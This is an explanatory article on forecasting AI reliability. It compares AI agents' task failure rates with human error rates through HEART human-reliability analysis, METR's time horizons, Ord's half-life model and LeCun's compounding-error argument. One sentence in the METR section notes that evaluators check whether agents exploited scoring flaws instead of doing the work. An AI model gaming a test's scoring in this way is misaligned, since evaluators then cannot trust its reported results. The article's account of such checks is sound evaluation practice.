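# Comparing AI failure rates with human error rates, and what the comparison predicts about reliability

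## How failure is measured in people and in AI systems

A failure rate is the share of attempts at a task that do not meet its success criterion. Forecasts of when AI will be reliable enough to use depend on comparing AI failure rates with those of the people who would otherwise do the same work. The questions are how low an AI system's failure rate must fall before the system is useful, and whether human error rates can help predict when that will happen. Engineers have estimated failure rates for people since the early 1960s, but systematic estimates for AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) are only a few years old. Two families of models relate the human rates to the AI rates.

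In degraded-human models, AI error is human error at a higher rate or over a shorter span of work. If these models are right, an AI system resembles a hurried or junior employee, failing in the same places as other people and for much the same reasons. Forecasting is then fairly simple in principle, because researchers can track the gap between human and AI error rates as it closes and estimate the date or threshold at which the system becomes useful. The checks that organisations already run on their staff, such as review by a colleague, should also work for AI systems.

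Different-failure models start from the claim that AI errors differ from human errors in kind, in where they occur or in their pattern. An AI system may fail a task that any trainee could do and pass one that defeats specialists. Copies of a single system may all make the same mistake, or make it without the hesitation that would alert a supervisor. If this is right, an AI system and a person with the same failure rate could differ greatly in usefulness, and no particular consequence would follow from the AI system reaching the human rate.

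### From single steps to whole jobs

Most work takes more than one step, and small error rates compound. Suppose a job has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before. The whole job then succeeds with probability $p^n$. A worker who gets 99 steps in 100 right therefore completes slightly fewer than half of all 69-step jobs successfully ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.4998$).

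Reliability engineers measure reliability in nines. A success rate of 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. Under the same assumptions, each further nine also allows a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

| Success per step | Steps at which the whole job first falls below 50% | Success on a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (one nine) | 7 | 0.003% |
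| 99% (two nines) | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% (three nines) | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% (four nines) | 6,932 | 99% |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, because real workers go back and fix errors. If a worker with a 1% error rate per step notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1%, and reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. The number of steps at which the worker has a 50% chance of having made no lasting error then rises from 69 to 693.

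The share of jobs a worker finishes depends on the average error rate per step, but also on whether the errors are independent. A worker who gets 99% of steps right, with independent errors, finishes about half of all 69-step jobs. A worker with the same average whose errors all fall in one job out of every hundred, a job this worker cannot do at all, finishes 99% of them.

The two workers differ in their hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step of a task, given no failure so far. The first worker's hazard rate is 1% at every step. The second worker's, taken across all jobs, is 1% at the first step and zero after that, because every job that fails does so at the first step. A hazard rate can also rise during a task, as it might for someone who gets tired.

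For AI systems, researchers usually plot a coarser measure, the success curve, which shows the probability of completing a task against the time a human needs for it. If the hazard per minute of human work were constant, the probability of success would halve each time the task length increased by a fixed amount. The half-life model, a well-known proposal, describes AI agents this way.

### How engineers estimate human error

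Nuclear plants use human reliability analysis to estimate how often an operator will turn the wrong valve. In a review, NASA counted about fifty published methods. According to the same review, Sandia National Laboratories developed an early one, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, and used it in defence work in 1961. In many of these methods, the analyst takes a nominal error probability for the type of task and multiplies it by factors for the conditions under which someone will do it. SPAR-H, one of the simpler methods, starts from 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action, and applies eight such factors.

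The ergonomist Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985. It lists nine generic types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a maximum multiplier. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) reports that unfamiliarity with a task can make an error about 17 times as likely, time pressure about 11 times, and boredom about 1.4 times.

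One formula combines the two lists. In the version that appears in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, slightly tidied, it runs:

$$P = P_0 \times \prod_i \left[(E_i - 1)\,a_i + 1\right]$$

$P_0$ is the nominal probability for the task type, $E_i$ is the maximum multiplier of condition *i*, and $a_i$ is the analyst's judgment, between 0 and 1, of how far that condition applies. A condition multiplies the probability by 1 if it is absent and by $E_i$ if it applies fully.

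In a stock example, a plant operator has to isolate a bypass route by following a procedure, with some checking. The nominal error probability for this type of task is 0.003. The operator is inexperienced, underrates the danger, and must do the reverse of what he is used to. Management wants to keep the plant running although it badly needs maintenance, and rumours of closure have hurt morale.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion judged to apply | Resulting factor |
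|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Reversed technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misperceived risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The five factors multiply to about 90, which raises the probability of the slip from 0.003 for a competent operator to 0.27 for this one, or more than one in four. The five maximum multipliers match HEART's published list, and none of them is among the six that Bell and Williams revised after reviewing some 25,000 papers and other sources.

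The proportions, however, come from the analyst's judgment, and halving all five lowers the answer from 27% to about 5%. The formula can also give results above 1. For the same task under full unfamiliarity, full time pressure and a reversed technique, it gives 3.4, which is not a probability, so analysts have to cap it. The problem is that the formula multiplies the conditions together as if they never overlapped, although an unfamiliar task is often also one that people misjudge.

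Data are also scarce. In their review, Bell and Williams found 180 papers that met their standard for usable evidence on the conditions. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, still list scarce data and reliance on expert judgment among the field's main limitations. Validation studies have found that HEART's estimates broadly correlate with known error rates. That makes them accurate enough for finding a plant's weak points, but much less accurate than one would want for predicting a date.

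Human reliability analysis is the oldest and most literal model of a degraded human. It starts with a competent person's base error rate and multiplies it for each stated condition that makes errors more likely. A forecaster who applies this model to AI in effect adds a 39th condition to the existing 38, that the worker is a machine, and expects its multiplier to shrink every year. Engineers can defend the existing multipliers with experiments that compared people working with and without each condition, but the 39th needs its own evidence. Several of the existing conditions also have no obvious counterpart in software, such as lost sleep, which multiplies the error rate by 1.2 for each 24 hours, or time of day, which accounts for a factor of 2.4 between the best and worst hours.

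### METR's time horizon

The best-known attempt to measure AI performance on a human scale comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a fitted curve predicts a stated chance of success for the AI, usually 50%.

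The method begins with a set of tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170. In a task that takes about three seconds, a worker picks the shell script out of four file names. In an hour-long task, the worker writes a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. In one eight-hour task, the worker has to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

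METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Their times and success rates on the same tasks as the AI are the human baseline. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. They calculated each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. They excluded failed attempts, many of which were on the longer tasks.

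Next, the agents attempt each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's later practice. Staff review suspicious runs to check whether the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, the pass mark represents human performance on that task.

The last step is to fit a curve for each agent:

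$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, and σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when *x* = 0. The fit estimates *h* and β. A task of length *h* makes the bracket zero, so *h* is the 50% horizon, while β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve crosses 0.8 at the 80% horizon, which, with natural logarithms, is *h* divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

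If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86. If the curve also holds at 99% reliability, a level many employers would insist on, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of 20 minutes and a 99% horizon of under half a minute.

METR is right not to publish such figures, because its method is weakest at the low failure rates that matter most for unsupervised use. The curve has only two parameters, so the results in the middle largely determine its shape at the ends. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, nearly all of them free of defects. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a flawless agent would succeed on at most 98% of them, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

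An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the apparent unreliability in the average therefore reflects a sharp division between tasks the agent can do and tasks it cannot, which is closer to the worker who always fails at a few jobs than to the one who makes mistakes at random.

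### Current horizons and what they measure

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kwa and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, or a little over threefold a year. METR needed the harder tasks because it considered readings above 16 hours on its previous set unreliable. The update also added more open-ended work, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes, and models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

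A horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for 27 hours, as people often assume. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed on several times faster than people do.

METR's professionals also come to each task without the background that a regular employee would have, which can make them much slower. On some of METR's internal software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held for the new tasks, 27 hours of a contractor's time would correspond to about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of a maintainer's. The comparison covers only a small set of problems from one organisation, so it is better evidence that the choice of human matters than of how much it matters.

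The human times are themselves somewhat uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 version of the task set, which contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts that need only the rate of growth are therefore better supported than forecasts of when AI will pass a particular number of hours.

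Even the rate of growth is hard to interpret. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. Difficulty for the AI systems rose with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Human time is a usable measure of difficulty for AI, but the relationship between the two varies with task length. A degraded-human forecast that extends a straight line assumes the relationship will stay constant at lengths where almost nobody has been timed.

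## The view that AI fails at a constant rate per unit of human work

METR's success curve shows how an agent's success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation, which is that an agent runs the same small risk of failing in each minute of work that a task would take a human. If so, its success rate decays exponentially with task length, as a radioactive sample decays with time, and a single number, the half-life, describes the agent. The half-life is the 50% time horizon that METR measures.

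Ord's puzzle about time horizons was why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour task, which looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. On his model, an agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance of getting through Tuesday's has only a one-in-four chance of getting through both.

### Deriving the half-life

Let λ be the hazard rate per minute of human work, and let *S*(*t*) be the chance that the agent succeeds at a task of length *t*. To get through a slightly longer task, the agent must get through the first *t* minutes and then avoid failing in the short extra stretch *dt*:

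$$S(t + dt) = S(t)\,(1 - \lambda\,dt)$$

So *S* shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, which means that $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$. Success reaches one half when $t = \ln 2/\lambda$. With $T_{50}$ as the name for that length, the formula becomes

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

Hazard is measured against the time a human would need for the task, so an agent that finishes a one-hour task in five minutes still faces an hour's worth of hazard. The best public models reached a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, which implies a hazard of about 1 in 2,300 per minute of human work.

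Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, because $0.5^{2t/T_{50}}$ is $0.5^{t/T_{50}}$ multiplied by itself. An agent that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks should succeed at 81% of two-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

Dividing a task into pieces also doesn't change the agent's chance of completing it. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a 60-minute task. If the same task is described as six 10-minute pieces, the agent has an 89% chance on each, and 0.89 to the sixth power is about 50%. With one 20-minute piece and forty 1-minute pieces, the agent has a 79% chance on the first and a 63% chance of completing all forty others, which again multiply to about 50%. The chance on each piece is 0.5 raised to the piece's length in hours, so multiplying the chances adds the lengths, and these always total one hour.

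METR's logistic curve doesn't have this property. With the slope that makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds at 64% of half-hour tasks. If two such tasks in a row were independent, the agent would succeed at both 42% of the time, yet the curve gives 50% for a one-hour task. Both figures can be right, because the halves of a real task need not be independent. But using the logistic curve means assuming that an agent's failure rate changes as a task goes on. The exponential is the only smooth curve with a constant failure rate, which is the best argument for treating it as the default.

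The same property makes the model memoryless. If an agent with a one-hour half-life has worked for two hours on a four-hour task without failing, it has a 25% chance of finishing, the same as if it were starting a two-hour task. A supervisor who finds no errors halfway through therefore has no reason to think the agent is less likely to fail in each remaining hour than it was before. Ord remarks that this would be surprising for an agent that reasons.

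METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task, because many workers could do them in parallel. By Ord's formula, an agent with a 27-hour half-life would get about 975 of them right, but its chance of getting all 1,000 right would be below one in 100 billion. Which figure matters depends on whether one wrong answer makes the others useless.

### What the model implies about high reliability

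The half-life model supplies by calculation the 99% horizon that METR declines to publish. Let $T_p$ be the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p*. Setting $0.5^{\,T_p/T_{50}} = p$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon of an agent whose 50% horizon is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 (about 1/3) | 8.7 hours |
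| 90% | 0.15 (about 1/7) | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/70) | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 (about 1/700) | 2.3 minutes |
| 99.99% | 0.000144 (about 1/7,000) | 14 seconds |

Beyond 99% reliability, each additional nine divides the horizon by ten. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a professional more than three days would succeed 99.9% of the time only on tasks that take the professional a little over two minutes.

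Only the 80% row can be checked directly against METR's published horizons. When Ord wrote, the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, where the constant-hazard model predicts 19. Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error, which is fair for one noisy measurement. But later 80% horizons also fell below the prediction. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that METR measured GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%, where the constant-hazard model predicts 44 minutes. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, but a constant hazard implies a ratio of three.

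One reasonable defense of the model is that METR's task lengths are uncertain. Some tasks marked as one hour are really 20 minutes of work, and others are three hours. These errors flatten any fitted curve and lower the measured 80% horizon, even if the true hazard is constant. It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains without redoing the fit.

Ord drew exponentials over METR's results for six agents and compared them with the logistic curves by eye. The exponentials fitted some agents better and others worse, and about as well overall. The exponential has one adjustable parameter to the logistic's two, so an equal fit counts in its favour. Ord called the result "merely suggestive" and asked for a formal test. In February 2026 he added a note to the essay accepting Gus Hamilton's finding that hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on.

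### Turning the half-life into a forecast

To predict dates with the model, a forecaster also needs to know how the hazard changes from one generation of agents to the next. If developers halve the hazard at every point of every task, the whole success curve stretches to twice its length, so the horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% all double. Ord points out that the horizons can all grow by the same factor only if the hazard falls by that factor throughout. In the results he used, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days, nearly the same rate, as expected if the hazard falls uniformly.

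This part of the argument doesn't require a constant hazard, because any success curve would stretch in the same way. But it assumes that the pattern continues at success rates nobody has measured. METR expects it to because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar, though 80% is a long way from 99.9%.

The 99% horizon is about 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Since 69 is roughly 2 to the power 6.1, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does, however long a doubling takes. Ord used METR's doubling time of seven months, while the last column of this table uses the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

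| Success rate | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Lag if horizons double every 7 months | Lag if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |
| 99.99% | 12.8 | 89 months | 46 months |

Ord rounded the 99% lag to four years and added two years for each further nine. At the newer pace, the 99% lag is less than two years and each further nine adds about 12 months.

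If a software job takes a skilled newcomer four hours, an agent with a 27-hour half-life should succeed at it about 90% of the time ($0.5^{4/27}$). To reach 99%, the agent would need a half-life of 276 hours, 69 times the length of the job. That is about ten times the present figure, or 3.4 doublings. If the half-life doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% around November 2027 and 99.9% a year later. At the old seven-month pace, the dates would be autumn 2028 and autumn 2030. In late 2025, the 50% horizon of the best agents was just passing the length of this job (METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes), so on the faster schedule, going from 50% to 99% success would take about two years.

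Because horizons grow exponentially, large errors in the inputs shift the predicted date only modestly. The 2.3-fold error in METR's horizons that ErnestScribbler considered amounts to 1.2 doublings, or about four months. The correction is larger if four hours is how long the job takes an employee who knows the code. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so the job would be 20 to 72 hours long on METR's scale, and the dates would slip by 8 to 15 months.

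Even the choice of curve matters less than one might expect. Using METR's logistic ratio of 1/200 for the 99% horizon, instead of the constant-rate ratio of 1/70, adds about six months to the 22 months.

The doubling time is the main concern because every lag is proportional to it. METR's January 2026 figures put it at 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Depending on which trend continues, the 99% lag is 39, 26 or 18 months. A forecaster must also assume that the trend lasts as long as the lag. For 99.99%, that means nearly four more years of growth at the current pace, during which the 50% horizon would grow about 7,000-fold, to task lengths for which no human baseline exists.

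### Long chains of subtasks

Ord suggests that the hazard is constant because long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Human time is then a rough count of subtasks, and it predicts AI failure because a task that takes people longer usually has more steps that can go wrong.

One possible mechanism is that each task consists of subtasks drawn from a large pool, such as fixing a dependency or working out an undocumented file format, and the agent cannot do some fraction *P* of the pool. A task with *n* subtasks then succeeds with probability $(1-P)^n$. If *P* is 2%, the agent succeeds at about half of all tasks with 34 subtasks. For small *P*, the half-life is about 0.69/*P* subtasks, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, *P* halves every 3.6 months.

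On this view, failure has little to do with chance, because an agent that can't do one of a task's subtasks will fail that task every time. An agent that makes random slips could have exactly the same success curve, but its results would vary more across repeated attempts at the same task. If GPT-5 had failed through random slips at the rate its half-life implies, METR's six attempts at each task should have all succeeded or all failed on only 3–7% of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long. They did so on about two thirds. Rerunning a failed task is therefore less likely to work than the word "hazard" suggests.

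Counting subtasks describes work only crudely. A long task may repeat the same few operations, so that it contains fewer distinct challenges than its length suggests, or it may offer several routes to the answer, so that one failure doesn't ruin the whole task. Both would make long tasks easier than the formula predicts. Planning makes them harder, because someone has to find the right subtasks before carrying them out, and in mathematics finding them is often the hard part. A constant hazard requires these effects to be small or to cancel out. Fithian's finding that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes suggests that they are neither small nor balanced in that range.

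This account also suggests a speculative explanation for the steady growth of horizons. Developers have trained models on exponentially growing amounts of data. If the share of subtasks that models can't do falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, horizons would grow exponentially too. The half-life would then grow more slowly if growth in the data supply slowed, and progress in software would do little for fields where practice data are scarce.

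Ord also concludes that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes", but the fit alone gives little support for this. The hazard rate includes only mistakes that make the task fail, so an agent that makes many mistakes and fixes most of them can have the same exponential curve as one that makes few and fixes none. Telling the two apart would require reading transcripts of their runs. Ord's better evidence is that people's success rate on METR's tasks fell more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hazard rate, perhaps because people fix more of their mistakes.

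### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

An earlier argument against large language models uses the same algebra as the half-life. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that this dooms them. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, according to a slide of LeCun's quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. With *e* at one in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun accepted that training can reduce *e*, but held that the problem would remain as long as models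 generate text this way.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but leaves open whether real systems satisfy the argument's assumptions, which seems right. The argument assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can undo them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself, and it often does. Models that write out their reasoning before answering use more tokens and get more answers right, which could not happen if each extra token only added risk. A commenter raises this objection under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*.

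The performance of current agents supports the same conclusion. If an agent writes a million tokens during a long task and succeeds half the time, LeCun's formula implies an error rate of about one in 1.4 million tokens. It is far more plausible that the agent makes many errors and fixes most of them.

Ord's model avoids this objection because it measures a task by the minutes a person would need, which stay the same however many tokens the agent spends checking its work. Extra reasoning that catches mistakes lowers the hazard. Exponential decay in Ord's model also doesn't imply that long tasks will stay out of reach, since the hazard itself has been falling exponentially. LeCun's formula leads to pessimism only if *e* stays roughly constant. If *e* halves on a regular schedule, the length of answer a model can produce at any given success rate doubles on the same schedule.

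### Ngo's t-AGI

The idea of measuring AI against human time also predates METR's data. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a scale based on human time limits. For most kinds of cognitive task, a *t*-AGI does better than the majority of human experts can do in time *t*. A 1-second AGI would have to beat experts given one second at tasks such as answering quick trivia questions, recognising objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and guessing what happens when someone pushes a string.

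*t*-AGI is a more demanding standard than a time horizon because it covers most cognitive tasks, while METR's suite is mainly software, and because it requires the AI to beat experts rather than meet a fixed pass mark. A system with a 27-hour time horizon therefore isn't necessarily a 27-hour AGI. But *t*-AGI doesn't include a success rate, so it can't be used to work out how often a system will fail on tasks shorter than *t*.

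Ngo expected the first 100*t*-AGIs to be far better than any human at tasks that take only time *t*. The half-life model turns that expectation into a testable failure rate. Under Ord's formula, an agent whose half-life is 100 times the length of a task fails it about 0.7% of the time ($1 - 0.5^{0.01}$). Whether that is far better than a person depends on how often people fail the same task.

### What the model assumes about people

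Ord's model measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and assumes that this length predicts how often an AI fails. It is a degraded-human model only in this limited sense. It does not claim that AI systems are like people with shorter attention spans, or assume that an AI fails at the same points as a person would or for the same reasons. An agent could fail in ways no human ever has and still fit the model exactly.

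Ord says that human time can't account for everything. AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that take people moments, and machines quickly do rote mathematics that would take people an extremely long time. His claim is about averages over a suite of tasks, and he says the hazard is only roughly constant even there. METR's tasks also all had automatic scoring, involved no other agents and set few limits on resources, so a half-life measured on them applies to that kind of work. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If an agent's half-life in some line of work is a hundredth of its half-life in software, the forecast for that work is two years later at the current pace.

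The half-life model assumes little about how agents fail, which also limits how an employer can use its result. Suppose an agent and a junior colleague both succeed at 90% of four-hour jobs. The model gives a date by which the agent should reach 99%, but no reason to expect that its remaining failures will be on jobs that look difficult, or that a reviewer who reliably catches the colleague's mistakes will also catch the agent's.

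## The view that AI should be judged against the human success curve

Ord's half-life model predicts when AI will reach a fixed success rate, such as 50% or 99%. Some forecasters prefer to compare AI with the human success curve, because people often miss those rates too on long tasks. METR's fitted curve puts the success rate of the professionals who provided its human baseline at about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and 22% on 16-hour tasks. An AI that completed 40% of 16-hour tasks would miss both fixed rates but succeed nearly twice as often as those professionals.

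### Why people failed METR's tasks

An earlier version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), contains the human figures. Professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts in the largest of METR's three task sets. METR fitted the same kind of curve to people as to AI systems and got a human 50% horizon of around 1.5 hours. It paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, so one would expect a figure nearer eight. Kwa and colleagues noted that, taken literally, the 1.5-hour figure meant the best models would overtake people in under seven months. GPT-5's horizon passed 1.5 hours five months later.

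METR gives the human figure little weight because many of the failures had causes that don't apply to AI. Some contractors lacked the expertise for the task they had taken on. Others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruptions. METR's pay scheme, which was meant to produce successful attempts, made this worse by making it profitable to guess quickly or to drop a hard task and start another.

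Contractors' lack of background could make their work worse as well as slower. METR gave one contractor a real issue from its own code, about how a statistical procedure weighted its data. A maintainer of the code fixed the issue in 20 minutes and got full marks. The contractor spent 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1, meaning the work needed changes before METR could use it.

For some tasks, the definition of success guarantees a high human failure rate. On METR's eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who spent about eight hours on them, so roughly half of such people will fail, however skilled the group is.

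These are good reasons to think the human curve is too low, but they don't justify ignoring it. Some of the human failures probably had causes that affect AI as well, such as tasks that required guessing. Employers also hire people who get bored or turn out to know less than they claimed. But an employer can give the job to someone who has done similar work before, which METR's curve doesn't reflect. The curve is probably best read as a minimum for what a well-chosen and motivated professional would achieve.

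### How failed attempts change the AI's horizon

Human failures also affect the scale METR uses to measure AI. METR bases a task's length on the times of the people who succeeded, partly because measuring how human success rises with time spent on each task would have taken far more attempts than it could collect. The people who succeed tend to be the faster ones. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and two others are still stuck after four. METR would record a two-hour task, although most of the people who tried it needed more than four hours.

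This makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes AI look less capable. The bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the contractors succeeded. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) confirmed that its estimates of task length would increase if it treated a failed attempt of *X* hours as evidence that the task takes more than *X* hours.

ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If it applied to the newest models, their 27-hour horizon would become 35 to 40 hours, a difference of one to two months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time hardly changes because the correction raises every horizon by a similar percentage.

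The correction could still be too small, because survival analysis, the usual method for such data, generally assumes that people who stop early would have taken about as long as those who carried on. Contractors who quit because they were stuck would have taken longer. ErnestScribbler also pointed out that METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, which can't be checked with the public data. If so, hard tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, and AI would be improving faster than METR's trend indicates. Correcting for this could change the doubling time, unlike the other corrections.

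### The length at which the curves cross

In *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026), a blogger proposed using the human success rates directly. An AI's horizon would be the length of the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as METR's contractors, the point where the two success curves cross.

The blogger's case against a fixed 50% standard is that nobody has shown that people can meet it at every length. Extended to tasks of one month, METR's human curve predicts a success rate of about 3%, so it is unclear why an AI should need 50% to count as human-level. (The 3% is for a calendar month of about 730 hours. For the 167 working hours that METR counts as a month, the curve gives about 7%.)

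People do complete month-long projects, but the blogger answers that length on METR's scale also stands for difficulty. A competent person usually finishes a month of routine programming because it divides into manageable pieces. A month-long task that continued METR's trend might be more like proving a difficult theorem. This is a good reason not to read too much into a one-month horizon, but it applies equally to the 3% figure, which describes tasks that nobody has written.

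To find the crossing, let *d* be the length of a task in minutes of human time. The AI's success curve and the human one are

$$P_{\text{AI}}(d) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta \log_2 d), \qquad P_{\text{human}}(d) = \sigma(\alpha_h + \beta_h \log_2 d)$$

These are METR's logistic curves in a different notation. The intercept α determines the success rate on a one-minute task, because $\log_2 1 = 0$. The slope β is negative and determines how much success falls each time the task doubles in length. The curves meet where the two expressions in brackets are equal, at a length $H_h$ that satisfies

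$$\alpha + \beta \log_2 H_h = \alpha_h + \beta_h \log_2 H_h$$

Solving for $H_h$ gives

$$H_h = 2^{(\alpha_h - \alpha)/(\beta - \beta_h)}$$

For GPT-5, α is 4.1 and β is −0.58, and for METR's contractors they are 2.55 and −0.39. The exponent is −1.55 divided by −0.19, or about 8.2, so the curves cross at around 286 minutes. With unrounded values, the blogger gets 269 minutes. Judging GPT-5 against people instead of a 50% success rate nearly doubles its horizon, from 2.3 hours to 4.5.

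| Task length | Human success rate on the fitted curve | GPT-5 success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

GPT-5 succeeds more often than the contractors on short tasks and less often on long ones. At the task length where their success rates are equal, both fail nearly two thirds of the time. GPT-5 is "human-level" at that length, but an employer who needs the work done might not want to depend on either GPT-5 or the contractors.

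Under the formula, the horizon can also become infinite. Plotting log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length turns both curves into straight lines. An AI line that starts higher than the human line but falls more steeply must cross it. As the AI's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator $\beta - \beta_h$ shrinks towards zero and the crossing moves to longer tasks. Once the lines are parallel, they never meet, and the AI is ahead at every length. By contrast, the 50% horizon, $2^{-\alpha/\beta}$, becomes infinite only if β reaches zero, which would mean that longer tasks were no harder than short ones.

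### Forecasts from the crossing point

The blogger calculated that the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continue, the horizon would reach one month in December 2026 on the human-relative measure and in November 2030 on METR's.

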